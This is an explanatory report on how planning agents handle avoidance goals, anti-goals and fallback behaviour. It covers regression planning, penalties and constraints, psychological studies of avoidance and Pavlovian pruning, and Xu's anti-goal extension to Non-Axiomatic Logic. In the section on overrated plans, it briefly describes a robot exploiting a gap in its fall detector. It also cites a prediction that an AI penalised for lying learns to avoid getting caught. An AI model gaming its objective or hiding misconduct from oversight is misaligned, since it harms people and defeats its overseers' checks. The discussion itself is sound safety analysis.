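# Avoidance goals and safe fallback behaviour in planning agents

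## Planning agents, goals and things to avoid

A planning agent is a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and chooses its actions based on those predictions. Delivery robots, self-driving cars and programs that book flights can all work this way. The designer normally states the agent's purpose as a goal, which is an event or state the agent should bring about. Almost every designer also specifies things the agent should avoid. For example, a delivery robot should bring coffee without scalding anyone. An event or state that the agent should prevent is an anti-goal, and the instruction to prevent it is an avoidance goal.

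For a planning agent, an instruction to avoid something differs from an instruction to reach something more than it seems to the person giving it. Standard planning methods were developed for reaching a destination, and an avoidance goal doesn't specify one. Designers therefore have to express it in another form, such as a penalty or a prohibition. They also have to choose a fallback, which is what the agent does when it has no plan it can rely on.

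### The planning loop

One example of a planning agent is a wheeled robot that carries parcels around one floor of an office building. It is at reception with a parcel for room 12 and the key card for that room's door. The short route follows a corridor past a stairwell with an open gate, which the robot can push shut. The long route goes through the mail room and stays well away from the stairs. The robot's goal is to reach room 12. Its avoidance goal is not to fall down the stairs, and the fall itself is the anti-goal.

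This robot closely resembles one that the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth have long used in their teaching. In *An Autonomous Delivery Robot*, from their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, they ask that their robot be "useful as well as safe". The floor map in Poole, Mackworth and Goebel's *Computational Intelligence Chapter 8, Lecture 1* (1999) already has stairs beside the numbered rooms.

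The robot needs a world model before it can plan. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, another part of the textbook, gives each action in the model a precondition, which specifies when the agent can carry the action out, and an effect, which specifies the resulting state. The robot can open the door of room 12 only if it is at the door and has the card; the effect is an open door. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, add that the model must also cover what happens if the agent does nothing. For example, a loaded trolley rolling towards the robot keeps rolling while the robot stands still. Effects can also be uncertain, since wheels slip, and then the model can at best include a probability for each possible result.

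Once it has a model, the agent puts together candidate plans, which are sequences of actions. Our robot has at least four: drive past the stairwell, shut the gate and then drive past, take the long way round, or stay at reception. Staying at reception is the null action, which means doing nothing and is always an option. The agent uses the model to predict each plan's outcome. It then evaluates the outcomes, usually by giving each a number, and picks the plan with the best outcome.

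*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) gives a worked example of that scoring for an agent that plans relief work after an earthquake. A plan gains 25 points if it gets a hospital running and 18 if it sets up a survivors' camp. It loses 5 points if it has people build a shelter within three time units of a tremor, and 10 if it continues water distribution after someone has detected poison in the water. The agent may carry out any plan with the highest total.

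After choosing a plan, the robot usually has to keep checking whether it still works, because it cannot know in advance whom it will meet in the corridor. If the plan has failed, the agent described by Shams and colleagues takes the state in which the plan broke off as a new starting point and plans again with the goals it has by then. The robot has to check and replan quickly, since taking ten minutes to work out the best way around a person would be too slow to avoid them.

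### Searching backwards from a goal

The loop does not include a method for generating candidate plans, and trying every sequence of actions is impractical. With five possible actions and plans ten steps long, there are nearly ten million sequences, most of them pointless. One standard remedy is to work backwards from the goal, which Poole and Mackworth call regression planning. Each point in the search is a subgoal, a set of conditions that must hold at some moment, and each link is an action that could be the last one taken before that moment.

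Here is how it goes for room 12.

1. The goal is {in room 12}. The action that achieves it is "enter", and its preconditions are that the robot is at the door and that the door is open. The new subgoal is {at door 12, door open}.
2. "Open the door" achieves the second of these conditions. It requires the robot to be at the door with the card, so the subgoal becomes {at door 12, has card}.
3. "Drive from reception to door 12" achieves the first condition and requires the robot to be at reception. The subgoal is now {at reception, has card}.

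Both conditions are true already, so the search stops. Read in the opposite order, the links give the plan: drive, open, enter.

The textbook's account of *Regression Planning* puts the rule for each step in one line. If *g* is the current subgoal and *a* the action, the next subgoal is

preconditions(*a*) ∪ (*g* \ effects(*a*)),

that is, everything *a* needs, together with every part of *g* that *a* does not itself achieve. Two tests keep the search honest. The action must achieve some part of *g*, and it must not undo any other part or lead to a subgoal that contradicts itself.

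The second test is needed at step 2. The search could also have tried "drive to door 12" there as the last action before entering, which gives the subgoal {at reception, door open}. But the door is shut at the start, and the robot can open it only from close by. Putting "open the door" before the drive would require the robot to be at reception and at door 12 at the same time, so the search drops that option.

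Each step in this procedure starts from something the agent is meant to make true. A weakness of the method is that the starting state does not constrain the backward search, except by providing hints about which subgoals are close, as described in Poole and Mackworth's slides on *Regression Planning* (2023). A forward planner has the opposite problem and may search far from the goal. Which is faster depends on how many options there are at each step and how good the hints are.

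### Penalties, constraints and the fallback

The plan "drive, open, enter" does not refer to the stairs. If "drive" covers both the short corridor and the long way round, the evaluation has to distinguish between the two routes, and the designer can achieve this in two different ways.

A penalty is a negative amount in the agent's objective that gains elsewhere can outweigh. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery is worth 10 points, that each minute costs 1 point, and that the robot has one chance in a thousand of slipping down the stairs if it drives past the open gate. The agent multiplies the penalty for a fall by the chance of one. The scores, rounded, come out like this:

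| Plan | Minutes | No penalty | Penalty of 500 | Penalty of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past the open stairwell | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Shut the gate, then drive past | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Take the long way round | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay at reception | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 500 does not change the robot's behaviour, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of incurring it lowers the expected score by only half a point, while shutting the gate lowers it by one. With a penalty of 5,000, the expected loss rises to five points, so the robot shuts the gate. But if the parcel is urgent medicine, worth 100 points and losing ten every minute, the robot takes the risk again even with the higher penalty, because driving straight past the open stairwell scores about 85 and shutting the gate first scores 80.

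A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet to be considered, however much the plan would gain. "No plan may bring the wheels within a metre of an open stairwell" is a constraint. It rules out the first row of the table for both medicine and junk mail.

Constraints can also rule out every plan. If the gate has jammed and someone has locked the mail room, the robot has no permitted way to room 12 and needs a fallback. It might wait at reception, return to its charger or call the porter. The robot also needs a trigger, which is a test that switches it from its plan to the fallback, such as "no permitted plan found within two seconds". Poole and Mackworth warn that even stopping, the obvious fallback for a moving robot, is error-prone, because momentum prevents the robot from stopping at once and people behind it may run into it if it brakes suddenly.

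### Two answers to the same anti-goal

"Stay away from the stairs" and "close the stair gate" both help keep the robot from falling, but they work differently, and the difference affects nearly everything a designer does about avoidance.

Staying away is passive avoidance, which means the agent avoids an outcome by not doing what would cause it. The robot may still be busy carrying its parcel through the mail room, but it leaves out the one action that could end in a fall. Closing the gate is active prevention, because the agent does something to stop the outcome from coming about in some other way.

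Passive avoidance is enough only when the danger comes from the agent's own actions. If the robot is at the top of the stairs and a trolley is rolling towards it from behind, holding still could get it knocked down them. It has to move out of the way or shut the gate in time. Active prevention requires a more detailed world model. To stay clear of the stairs, the robot needs to know that driving near them can lead to a fall. To use the gate, it also needs to know that gates exist, that it can move this one, and that shutting it can prevent a fall that would otherwise happen. Shutting the gate also has side effects, since it protects the robot on later trips but gets in the way of people who want to use the stairs.

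*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) makes the same distinction with a simulated light and button. The program leaves the button alone if pressing it while the light is on causes "hurt", and presses it if hurt follows the light unless the button is pressed.

### Where the word "anti-goal" comes from

The term "anti-goal" has at least three meanings in the literature, and one is nearly the reverse of the others. In psychology, Carver and Scheier (1998) used it in *Discrepancy-Enlarging Loops, and Three Further Issues* as part of their theory of how people regulate their own behaviour. Their anti-goal is a value that a person tries to get away from, the counterpart of a standard that the person tries to match. Further away is better, at least until some other aim takes over.

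In requirements engineering, the work of deciding what software must do before it is written, an anti-goal is an attacker's aim. Van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, gives the example of an online bank. One of the bank's security goals is that no unauthorised person should know both an account number and its PIN. Negating that goal produces an anti-goal, which is an attacker's aim of knowing both. The analyst then asks who would want this and why, and breaks the aim down until it reaches steps the attacker can carry out or weaknesses in the software. Van Lamsweerde classes the bank's own wish to keep the PIN secret as a goal with the label "Avoid".

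In the rest of this report, an anti-goal is an event that the agent itself has the goal of preventing, as in Xu's work on reasoning systems. The agent does not have to keep any particular distance from a hazard, so a robot that passes within a hand's breadth of the stairs without falling has met its avoidance goal.

### Types of goal in agent programming

Agent programming is the field that builds software agents out of explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and it has long sorted goals by type. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, reviewed the types then in common use. An achievement goal is to reach a certain state of affairs, and a maintenance goal is to keep one. A perform goal is to carry out certain actions, and a query goal is to obtain a piece of information. The first two have short translations into temporal logic, a notation for statements about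 sequences of states:

- achieve: ◇(in room 12), "at some time the robot is in room 12";
- maintain: □(not fallen), "at all times the robot has not fallen".

That list has no separate entry for avoidance. Researchers usually express it as maintaining the absence of something, as in the second formula. Poole and Mackworth do the same when they give "not to make a mess or hurt anyone" as a maintenance goal for their robot. Avoidance as a separate goal type came from requirements engineering, which labels goals Achieve, Maintain and Avoid. In *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, Braubach and Pokahr used avoidance to criticise the definition proposed by van Riemsdijk and colleagues, under which a goal represents developments that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. They argued that this definition fits avoidance badly because doing nothing may be better than any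 action available to the agent.

Maintenance goals can be reactive or proactive, as Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) explain in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*. A reactive agent waits until the condition fails and then restores it, which works for controlling room temperature but not for keeping a robot from falling down a stairwell. A proactive agent anticipates the failure and acts to prevent it. Dastani and colleagues also allow goals that hold for a limited time. In their example, an assistant must not book travel until someone has approved the budget. A similar goal for the robot would be not to enter the corridor until the gate is shut.

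Research has focused mostly on achievement goals. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues found that these had received the most attention, and three years later Dastani and colleagues noted the same of earlier work. Every goal in the earthquake planner of Shams and colleagues is an achievement goal. Textbooks have a similar emphasis. In an exercise in *Planning and Acting in the Real World*, a chapter of their standard artificial intelligence textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note that the goals treated so far need to hold at only one time step. They point out that throwing a chandelier in the air does not achieve the goal of suspending it above the ground, then ask the student to work out how to extend the formalism. The first edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook explains backward search only for achievement goals and refers readers to an exercise for maintenance goals.

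## Why avoiding an outcome is harder than reaching one

There are at least five arguments that avoiding an outcome is harder than reaching one. They rest on different assumptions, and each fits some agents better than others. Two strong objections to them are that whether a value is positive or negative is largely a matter of convention, and that doing nothing is often enough to avoid harm. The preference for achievement goals in research could also be an accident of history. "The robot is in room 12" and "the robot is not at the bottom of the stairs" are both conditions on the state of the world, so a planner that can handle one might be expected to handle the other.

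### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The robot's one-in-a-thousand chance of falling as it drives past the open stairwell is a small risk for one trip, but the avoidance goal applies to every trip. If *p* is the chance of a fall on each trip, the chance that the robot gets through *n* trips without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 1,000 trips this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 10,000 trips only about one robot in 22,000 would still be upright.

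Now suppose the card reader at room 12 is faulty and accepts the card only one time in ten. A failed swipe does no harm, so the robot can keep trying. The chance that at least one of fifty swipes works is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, so the robot will almost always get in. But if it passes the stairs safely 999 times out of 1,000, it will probably fall within its first thousand trips. To have a 99% chance of completing those trips without falling, it would need to reduce the risk per trip to about one in 100,000.

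The arithmetic is right, but much of the contrast comes from the choice of example, in which failed swipes do no harm. If each had a 0.1% chance of setting off the fire alarm, fifty of them would set it off about 5% of the time. Reaching a goal can also take many steps that all have to work. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 37% of the time. Keeping a server room cool sounds like a positive task, but it is hard in the same way as staying off the stairs. The difficulty depends on whether a condition has to hold once or throughout, and an avoidance goal nearly always has to hold throughout.

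The calculation also assumes that each trip carries the same risk, independent of earlier trips. If the robot improves so quickly that the risk halves after every trip, its total risk stays below 0.2% no matter how many trips it makes. The figure of one in a thousand may also express the designer's uncertainty about the robot. For example, one robot in a thousand might have a loose wheel and fall on its first trip, while the rest never fall. The risk on the first trip is then the same as before, but 99.9% of the robots are still upright after 1,000 trips. If the designer can compute a safe set, the risk per step inside it is zero as long as the model is right.

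### Moving away without a destination

An anti-goal specifies what an agent should move away from, but not where it should go. Carver and Scheier describe this in terms of feedback loops. A person with a goal acts to reduce the discrepancy between their present condition and a reference value, while a person with an anti-goal acts to increase it, which they compare to antigravity.

A loop that enlarges a discrepancy has no natural stopping point. Suppose the robot starts one metre from a reference point and changes its distance by 10% with every move. If the point is a goal, the distance after fifty moves is 0.9⁵⁰ metres, about half a centimetre, and the robot has effectively arrived. If the point is an anti-goal, the distance is 1.1⁵⁰ metres, about 117 metres, and still growing. The robot may also have met another hazard on the way, since moving away from the stairs can mean moving towards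 the loading dock.

Carver and Scheier expect another aim to take over at some point, and this aim works through a loop that reduces a discrepancy. For the robot, it could be reaching a charger twenty metres from the stairs. The robot would start moving because of the anti-goal and stop when it reached the charger.

The lack of direction gets worse as the agent can move in more dimensions. A designer who uses only markers that a robot moves away from needs two markers, one on each side, to hold it at one spot in a corridor. In an open lobby, the designer needs at least three to surround the spot, and for a drone that can also fly up and down, at least four. One marker that the robot moves towards is enough in each case.

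Elliot, Schüler and colleagues make a similar claim about people in *Avoidance motivation is resource depleting* (2012). They argue that avoidance gives a person something to stay away from but no concrete direction, so it provides neither guidance nor a clear sense of progress. In one questionnaire they describe, students chose between two versions of the same aim, such as not wanting to neglect their hobbies and wanting regular time for them. Only the second version suggests an action, which is to keep some time free.

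The experiments that Elliot and colleagues review test the drawbacks of avoidance more than this explanation. In one, 78 Dutch students did sums such as 114/2 − 58. They could lose a point for a wrong answer on some problems and win a point for a right answer on others. Students who had eight seconds per problem did worse than students who had eighteen on the problems where they could lose a point, but not significantly worse on the problems where they could win one. In another, 79 American students wrote a story about a cartoon mouse that either died in the claws of an owl or found its cheese, and then searched rows of letters for targets. Time pressure hurt performance in both groups, but more in the group that wrote about the mouse dying.

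A student doing sums knows to aim for the right answer, whether the task is to gain points or to avoid losing them, so a lack of direction cannot explain why avoidance is harder under time pressure. Elliot and colleagues suggest that avoidance uses up a limited pool of mental resources, but large replication studies have since given that idea little support. Elliot and colleagues also list cases where avoidance helps, including tasks that need close attention to detail and some attempts to give up smoking.

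Whether a planning program lacks direction in this way depends on how it represents its objectives. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, gives no direction even for goals. In *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) instead proposes treating a goal as a model of how the agent wants the world to be, so that one can talk about the distance to a goal and moving towards it. He calls the idea fairly inchoate, but if it is right, a model of a wanted world can guide the search for a plan in a way that a model of an unwanted world cannot. Backward search has a similar limitation, because it needs a condition to work back from.

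People may get around the problem by choosing a destination to reach instead. In *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, researchers recorded people's brain activity while they learned to avoid harm, using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. When participants planned in an aversive context, their brains preferentially reactivated the goal states that they went on to choose. This suggests that they turned the goal of avoiding one state into the goal of reaching another. The robot does the same when it takes the route through the mail room.

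### Overrated plans and underrated plans

Every agent that picks the plan with the highest estimated value will sometimes estimate wrongly. In *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that overly pessimistic estimates of reward are manageable but overly optimistic ones can be catastrophic, because an agent seeks out whatever it overrates.

In the earlier robot example, where a fall carries a penalty of 5,000 points, shutting the gate and driving past is worth 8 points and taking the long way round is worth 6. If the robot wrongly estimates the gate plan at −20, it takes the long way round and loses two points. But suppose the designer's fall detector registers only falls in which the robot tips over. The robot might then estimate an odd plan that sends it bumping down the stairs upright at 30 points, when the plan's true value is thousands of points below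 zero. The robot will choose that plan every time because it has the highest estimate, whereas an agent that picked plans at random would rarely choose it.

Considering more plans makes this worse. If one plan in 1,000 is badly overrated, an agent that considers 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of considering at least one that is badly overrated. The calculation is the same as for the stairs, with plans in place of trips.

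The argument applies to every optimiser, but it matters most for avoidance goals. If a designer leaves a useful plan out of the robot's list of ways to succeed, the robot uses another one, but if a harm is missing from the list of things to avoid, the robot overrates every plan that causes it. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on how designers should reward AI systems, predicts that a system penalised in training for lying and stealing will end up trying not to get caught, because it can't tell that penalty from one for getting caught. This is a theoretical argument about future systems, not an experimental result.

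Pessimism about a plan does little harm only if the agent has other good plans. If someone has locked the mail room, the gate plan is the only good one left, and a robot that underrates it stays at reception. When a few plans are worth far more than the rest, missing them through pessimism can do more harm than a few small errors of optimism.

For an agent that learns from experience, underrating a plan can be worse than overrating it. The agent tries the plans it overrates, gets less than it expected and corrects its estimates. It never tries the plans it underrates, so those errors can last indefinitely. Christiano is right that overrating is the greater danger when a mistake is fatal or very damaging, as a fall downstairs is for a robot. When mistakes do little harm, an agent may do better to start out too optimistic.

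### Thoughts that end too soon

To shut the gate before the trolley arrives, the robot must first predict that the trolley will hit it. An ordinary planning program does this easily, gives a low score to the branch in which the robot falls, and moves on to the next branch. An agent has difficulty when it uses the same evaluation to rank its plans and to decide what to consider further.

An agent might have only one thought at a time. If a thought scores well, the agent keeps it, acts on it and lets it lead to further thoughts. If it scores badly, the agent drops it and tries another, much as a swimming bacterium keeps its heading while conditions improve and turns at random when they get worse. "The trolley knocks me down the stairs" scores very badly, so the agent drops it before reaching "unless I shut the gate", which would have scored well. Such an agent would be good at working out how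 outcomes it hopes for might happen, but poor at doing the same for outcomes it fears.

Some evidence suggests that people break off planning in this way. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers planned routes between six boxes on a screen. At each box they chose between two keys, each leading to a different box. They practised until they could reach a given box in a set number of moves nine times out of ten, and then the experimenters attached money to the moves. A move could win 20 or 140 pence, lose 20 pence, or bring a large loss. In each round the volunteers had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible, and eight moves allow 256 different sequences.

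The large loss was 140 pence for fifteen volunteers, 100 for sixteen and 70 for the other fifteen. A volunteer who stopped thinking about a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss would miss any large gain that came after it. Stopping there cost nothing in the 140-pence group, because there was always an equally good sequence without the loss. It cost money in the 100-pence group and more in the 70-pence group. Volunteers who cut their planning short only when it made sense would therefore have done it least in the 70-pence group.

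To measure this, Huys and colleagues fitted a model in which a person values a move as

payoff + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation,

where γ is the probability that the person stops thinking at that point. They estimated one γ for moves with a large loss and another for all other moves. For example, losing 70 pence and then gaining 140 is worth 70 pence overall. To someone who stops at the loss half the time, it looks worth −70 + 0.5 × 140, which is nothing, and to someone who stops more often it looks like a loss.

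The volunteers stopped thinking ahead more often at large losses than elsewhere. This held for 14 of the 15 people in the 70-pence group, 12 of 16 in the 100-pence group and 14 of 15 in the 140-pence group. The tendency did not differ reliably between the groups, although it cost money in one and nothing in another. Huys and colleagues call it Pavlovian pruning because it looks like a reflex triggered by a loss rather than a strategy. A model in which people always think through to the end predicted 77% of the choices. The best model, which included pruning and a learned attraction to boxes that had paid well before, predicted 91%.

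Giving losses too much weight does not seem to fully explain the volunteers' choices. To make the same choices after considering the whole sequence, they would have had to treat a loss of 100 pence followed by a gain of 140 as if the loss were 240. They did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but adding pruning to the model still improved its fit after the researchers allowed for this. The volunteers also coped better with early losses. In the 70-pence group, they would accept a loss at the start of a three-move problem to reach the gain after it, but they tended to avoid the same moves at the end of a five-move problem.

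Other researchers found the same pattern in *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, using a harder version of the task in which people had nine seconds to plan three to five moves and had to remember the payoffs. The model with pruning again explained behaviour best, and people with the disorder pruned more strongly. Lally, Huys and colleagues (2017) studied the brain mechanism in *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning*. They describe pruning as a reflex in which people neglect the part of the decision space beyond a salient bad outcome.

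These results support only part of the argument. The volunteers missed gains that came after a loss, but they were good at avoiding the loss itself, which only required pressing the other key. The task included no move that would have stopped an impending loss, so it did not test whether pruning makes people worse at active prevention. The results do suggest that people plan badly for what happens after a first setback, which is when a fallback would matter.

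### Learning from nothing

The robot learns that its plan works when it gets into room 12, but it learns very little from getting past the stairs without falling, because a worse plan would nearly always have had the same result.

Suppose the designer thinks the latch on the stair gate is equally likely to hold or to be broken. The robot cannot fall if the latch holds, but falls on one trip in a thousand if it is broken. After 1,000 trips without a fall, the designer should still think there is a 27% chance that the latch is broken, down from 50%. A single fall would have proved that it was broken. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 100,000 per trip would take about 300,000 trips without a fall.

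An agent that stays away learns even less. If the robot always goes through the mail room, it will never learn that the porter has put a permanent barrier across the stairs. Elliot and colleagues describe a related problem in people, who can get relief at best from successful avoidance. For a learning program, relief can work as a signal. If the program predicts a loss of five points and loses nothing, the result is five points better than predicted. But as the predicted loss falls to zero, so does the signal, and the program then learns nothing new about the hazard from a safe trip.

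A planning agent can partly make up for this because it has a model. It can simulate falls and learn from near misses, such as a wheel coming within a few inches of the top step. Some methods also aim to teach an agent what to avoid without a single failure. All of these depend on someone having described the danger well enough beforehand.

### The objection from the zero point

In standard decision theory, there is no real difference between a bad outcome and the absence of a good one, although several of these arguments assume there is. Adding the same number to the value of every outcome changes no choice. With the large penalty, the robot's four plans score 4, 8, 6 and 0, and the robot shuts the gate. Subtract 20 from each, and they score −16, −12, −14 and −20. Every score is now negative, as if the robot were choosing between harms, but it still shuts the gate. An agent that only compares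 totals will therefore behave the same whether it gains a point for staying upright or loses a point for falling.

This is correct only if the constant is the same for every plan, and designers can easily apply it where that condition does not hold. If the designer adds two points for every minute of driving, the three routes to room 12, which take one, two and four minutes, score 6, 12 and 14. The robot now chooses the slowest route because it earns the most points for driving time.

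Adding a constant to every reward also matters while an agent is learning. Many learning programs try an action and then make it more or less likely in proportion to the reward. Suppose the robot tries two routes equally often, and the good one has a reward of +1 and the bad one −1. In a simple version of this method, a trip on either route shifts the robot towards the good one by 0.5, because the negative reward moves it away from the bad one. If both rewards are raised by 10, a trip on the good route shifts the robot towards it by 5.5, but a trip on the bad route, whose reward is now 9, shifts it towards the *bad* route by 4.5. The average shift is still 0.5 towards the good route, but each individual shift is mostly noise. The constant doesn't change the average because the robot's probabilities always sum to one, so the effects of adding the same amount to every reward cancel out. The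 variance grows roughly with the square of the constant once the constant is large.

With enough trips, the robot learns the same thing either way. An agent that only ever sees a small part of its world does not make enough trips for this, so a badly placed zero can cause lasting errors in what it learns.

Some theories do give zero a meaning. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of a proposition is how welcome it would be as news, and something the agent already knows has a value of zero. So if a fall has a probability of 0.001 and a value of −999, not falling has a value of +1. The values have opposite signs, but the second is much smaller in size because the robot already expected not to fall. This is another form of the learning problem, since news that an agent expects carries little information.

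Attraction and aversion may also be different states of mind, regardless of the numbers used to represent them. *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* (Ayars, 2024) divides desire into these two kinds, with attraction pulling a person towards a delicious meal and aversion pushing a person away from being covered in spiders. If so, whether a value is positive or negative matters in people because of how their minds work, but an engineer can build a planner without these two states.

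### Doing nothing

The simplest objection is that avoiding an outcome, considered purely as a task, is often easier than reaching one. A robot parked at reception avoids falling down the stairs with no route, no search and hardly any model. No achievement goal is that easy to meet unless the agent has already met it.

Avoidance becomes hard again when the robot also has parcels to deliver. If each trip past the stairs carries a risk of one in a thousand, and the owner will accept a total risk of 1%, the robot can make ten trips and must then stay parked permanently. Staying parked also does nothing about the rolling trolley. So avoidance is hard when the agent has to be useful, or when the harm will happen even if the agent does nothing.

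### Which agents the arguments fit

Small risks compound for every agent that keeps exposing itself to danger. Even a perfect planner with a perfect model could only choose the least risky plan. It would have none of the other difficulties, because it could compare every possible plan at its true value.

Real planners consider only some of the possible plans and estimate their values imperfectly. An agent that plans backwards from a target, or steers by its distance from one, gets little guidance from an outcome to avoid until someone restates it as a state to reach. With more computing power, an agent can search more widely and depend less on having a target, but it is also more likely to find a plan whose harm the designer forgot to count.

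The problem of uninformative success and the zero point both matter for agents that learn mainly by trial. The argument about unpleasant thoughts applies to the fewest agents. It fits people, at least in part, and it would fit an artificial agent whose designers let the value of a thought determine whether the agent keeps thinking it. Designers can avoid this problem by having the agent predict what will happen before judging it.

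## Why "avoid G" differs from "achieve not-G"

Designers often express an avoidance goal by negating an ordinary goal, so that "avoid a fall" becomes "bring about no fall". A planner that works backwards from its goals can act differently on the two. Almost nothing the delivery robot does, including beeping or flashing its lights, ends in a fall down the stairs. A planner that looks for actions leading to "no fall" will therefore find beeping, and may beep in order to achieve its goal.

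Xu describes this error in Non-Axiomatic Logic, a logic for programs that must act with too little knowledge and computing power. Xu proposes treating anti-goals as a separate kind of statement.

### Counting evidence

In this logic, every statement has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. If *w* is the number of relevant observations and *w*⁺ the number that support the statement,

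frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*,  confidence = *w* / (*w* + 1).

Suppose a program has pressed a button ten times while a light was on, and seven of those presses were followed by something harmful, which Xu calls "hurt". The statement "(light, press) ⇒ hurt", where the arrow means "leads to", then has a frequency of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.91. After 100 presses and 70 hurts, the frequency is still 0.7, but the confidence rises to 0.99.

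The program plans by backward inference. If *A* leads to *C*, and *C* is a goal, then *A* becomes a goal. The logic calculates the new goal's strength by treating each goal *G* as the implication "*G* ⇒ *D*", where *D* is a placeholder for everything the program is currently trying to bring about. "*A* ⇒ *C*" and "*C* ⇒ *D*" together give "*A* ⇒ *D*". The conclusion's frequency is the product of the two premises' frequencies, and its confidence is that product multiplied by both premises' confidences.

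*A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that the program uses each goal it derives in this way to adjust how desirable the event is overall, and pursues only events that score high enough.

### A reason to press the button

Xu's example needs two beliefs and a goal, each with a confidence of 0.99:

- (light, press) ⇒ hurt, with frequency 0.7;
- press ⇒ not hurt, with frequency 0.9;
- the goal "not hurt", with frequency 1.0.

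The beliefs are compatible. If one press in seven happens under the light, and pressing in the dark never hurts, then 10% of all presses hurt. The sensible policy is to avoid pressing the button under the light and ignore it the rest of the time.

Backward inference instead makes pressing a goal, because pressing usually leads to "not hurt", which is itself a goal. The new goal has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.88. When the light is on, pressing leads to hurt seven times in ten, so that belief counts against pressing with a frequency of only 0.7. The program can therefore press in the dark for no reason and keep pressing when the light comes on.

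The program presses the button under the light only because it makes a second mistake, letting a general belief about pressing outweigh a specific one about pressing under the light. If it always used its most specific belief, it would not press the button there. Pressing in the dark is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because the belief that no hurt follows a press is true. But no hurt would have followed without a press either, and the belief doesn't include that information.

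A classical backward planner has some protection, because it stops searching if its goal is already true. But a robot that is upright now may still need to act to stay upright.

### Two meanings of "not hurt"

Xu traces the error to the negation, which can apply to either side of the arrow:

- (not hurt) ⇒ *D*: the absence of hurt helps to bring about what the program is aiming for;
- hurt ⇒ (not *D*): hurt leads to the opposite of what the program is aiming for.

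If the absence of hurt is a goal, anything that produces it is worth doing, including pressing. If hurt is only something to avoid, an action does not become more worthwhile because a moment without hurt follows it. The old notation used the same expression for both goals.

The existing logic did not define "not *D*", so Xu adds it as the opposite of the desired state. An anti-goal *G* stands for "*G* ⇒ not *D*", and *G*'s aversion-value is the frequency and confidence of that implication. Because negation in this logic swaps the evidence for and against a statement, an event with an aversion of 0.9 has a desirability of 0.1. If there is no evidence on either side, the confidence is zero and the program treats the event as neither desirable nor aversive.

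The program derives anti-goals by working backwards, as it does with goals. If *A* leads to *C*, and *C* is an anti-goal, then *A* becomes an anti-goal. In the example, pressing under the light leads to hurt, so it becomes an anti-goal with a frequency of 0.7 and a confidence of about 0.69. In the dark, the program has no strong reason to press.

The agent still has a weak goal of pressing, because the logic treats "press ⇒ not hurt" at 0.9 as equivalent to "press ⇒ hurt" at 0.1. Carrying the aversion to being hurt back along the second implication makes pressing an anti-goal with a frequency of 0.1. Swapping the evidence turns this into a goal of pressing with a frequency of 0.9, the same as before, but its confidence drops from 0.88 to about 0.10.

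Hammer and Lofthouse, in *'OpenNARS for Applications'*, describe a program based on the logic that combines the two numbers into one score:

confidence × (frequency − ½) + ½.

A score of ½ means no preference. Pressing in the dark scores 0.85 if "not hurt" is a goal and 0.54 if hurt is an anti-goal. Their program carries out only actions that score above a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.6 it would press in the first case and stay idle in the second. Xu's separation therefore works in this example only if the threshold is high enough.

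### What would have happened otherwise

Carrying aversion backwards explains passive avoidance, but it can only weigh against acting. For active prevention, Xu adds an operation called "prevent". If hurt is an anti-goal, preventing hurt is a goal, and the program can search backwards from that goal as usual. The operation also turns goals into anti-goals, so if food is a goal, preventing food is an anti-goal.

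The program still has to learn which actions prevent what. Xu's rule requires two beliefs about the same condition:

- with the action, the event does not happen;
- without the action, the event happens.

Xu's example is a fan in a hot room. If the machine stays cool with the fan on and overheats with it off, the fan prevents overheating. Without the belief that the machine overheats with the fan off, the program couldn't distinguish the fan from a radio that happened to be playing.

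This requirement is a problem when the harm is serious, because a program that collects the evidence itself has to let the harm happen at least once. The comparison can also mislead. If the delivery robot shuts the stair gate only when the corridor is crowded, more falls may follow a shut gate than an open one, because crowds cause falls. Acting at random avoids this problem, just as random assignment does in a medical trial, but it is dangerous near a stairwell.

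### Four cases with one light and one button

Xu tested the rules with a small simulated program in four situations.

| Situation | After the light comes on | Given to the program | Action it settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act to gain | Food follows if it presses | Food is a goal | Press |
| Hold back to avoid | Hurt follows if it presses | Hurt is an anti-goal | Do nothing |
| Act to avoid | Hurt follows unless it presses | Hurt is an anti-goal | Press |
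| Hold back to gain | Food follows unless it presses | Food is a goal | Do nothing |

Each run lasted 160 cycles. For the first 80, the program pressed or didn't press at random, which gave it experience of both. For the last 80, it acted on its conclusions. Xu kept score outside the program, counting +1 for each food and −1 for each hurt.

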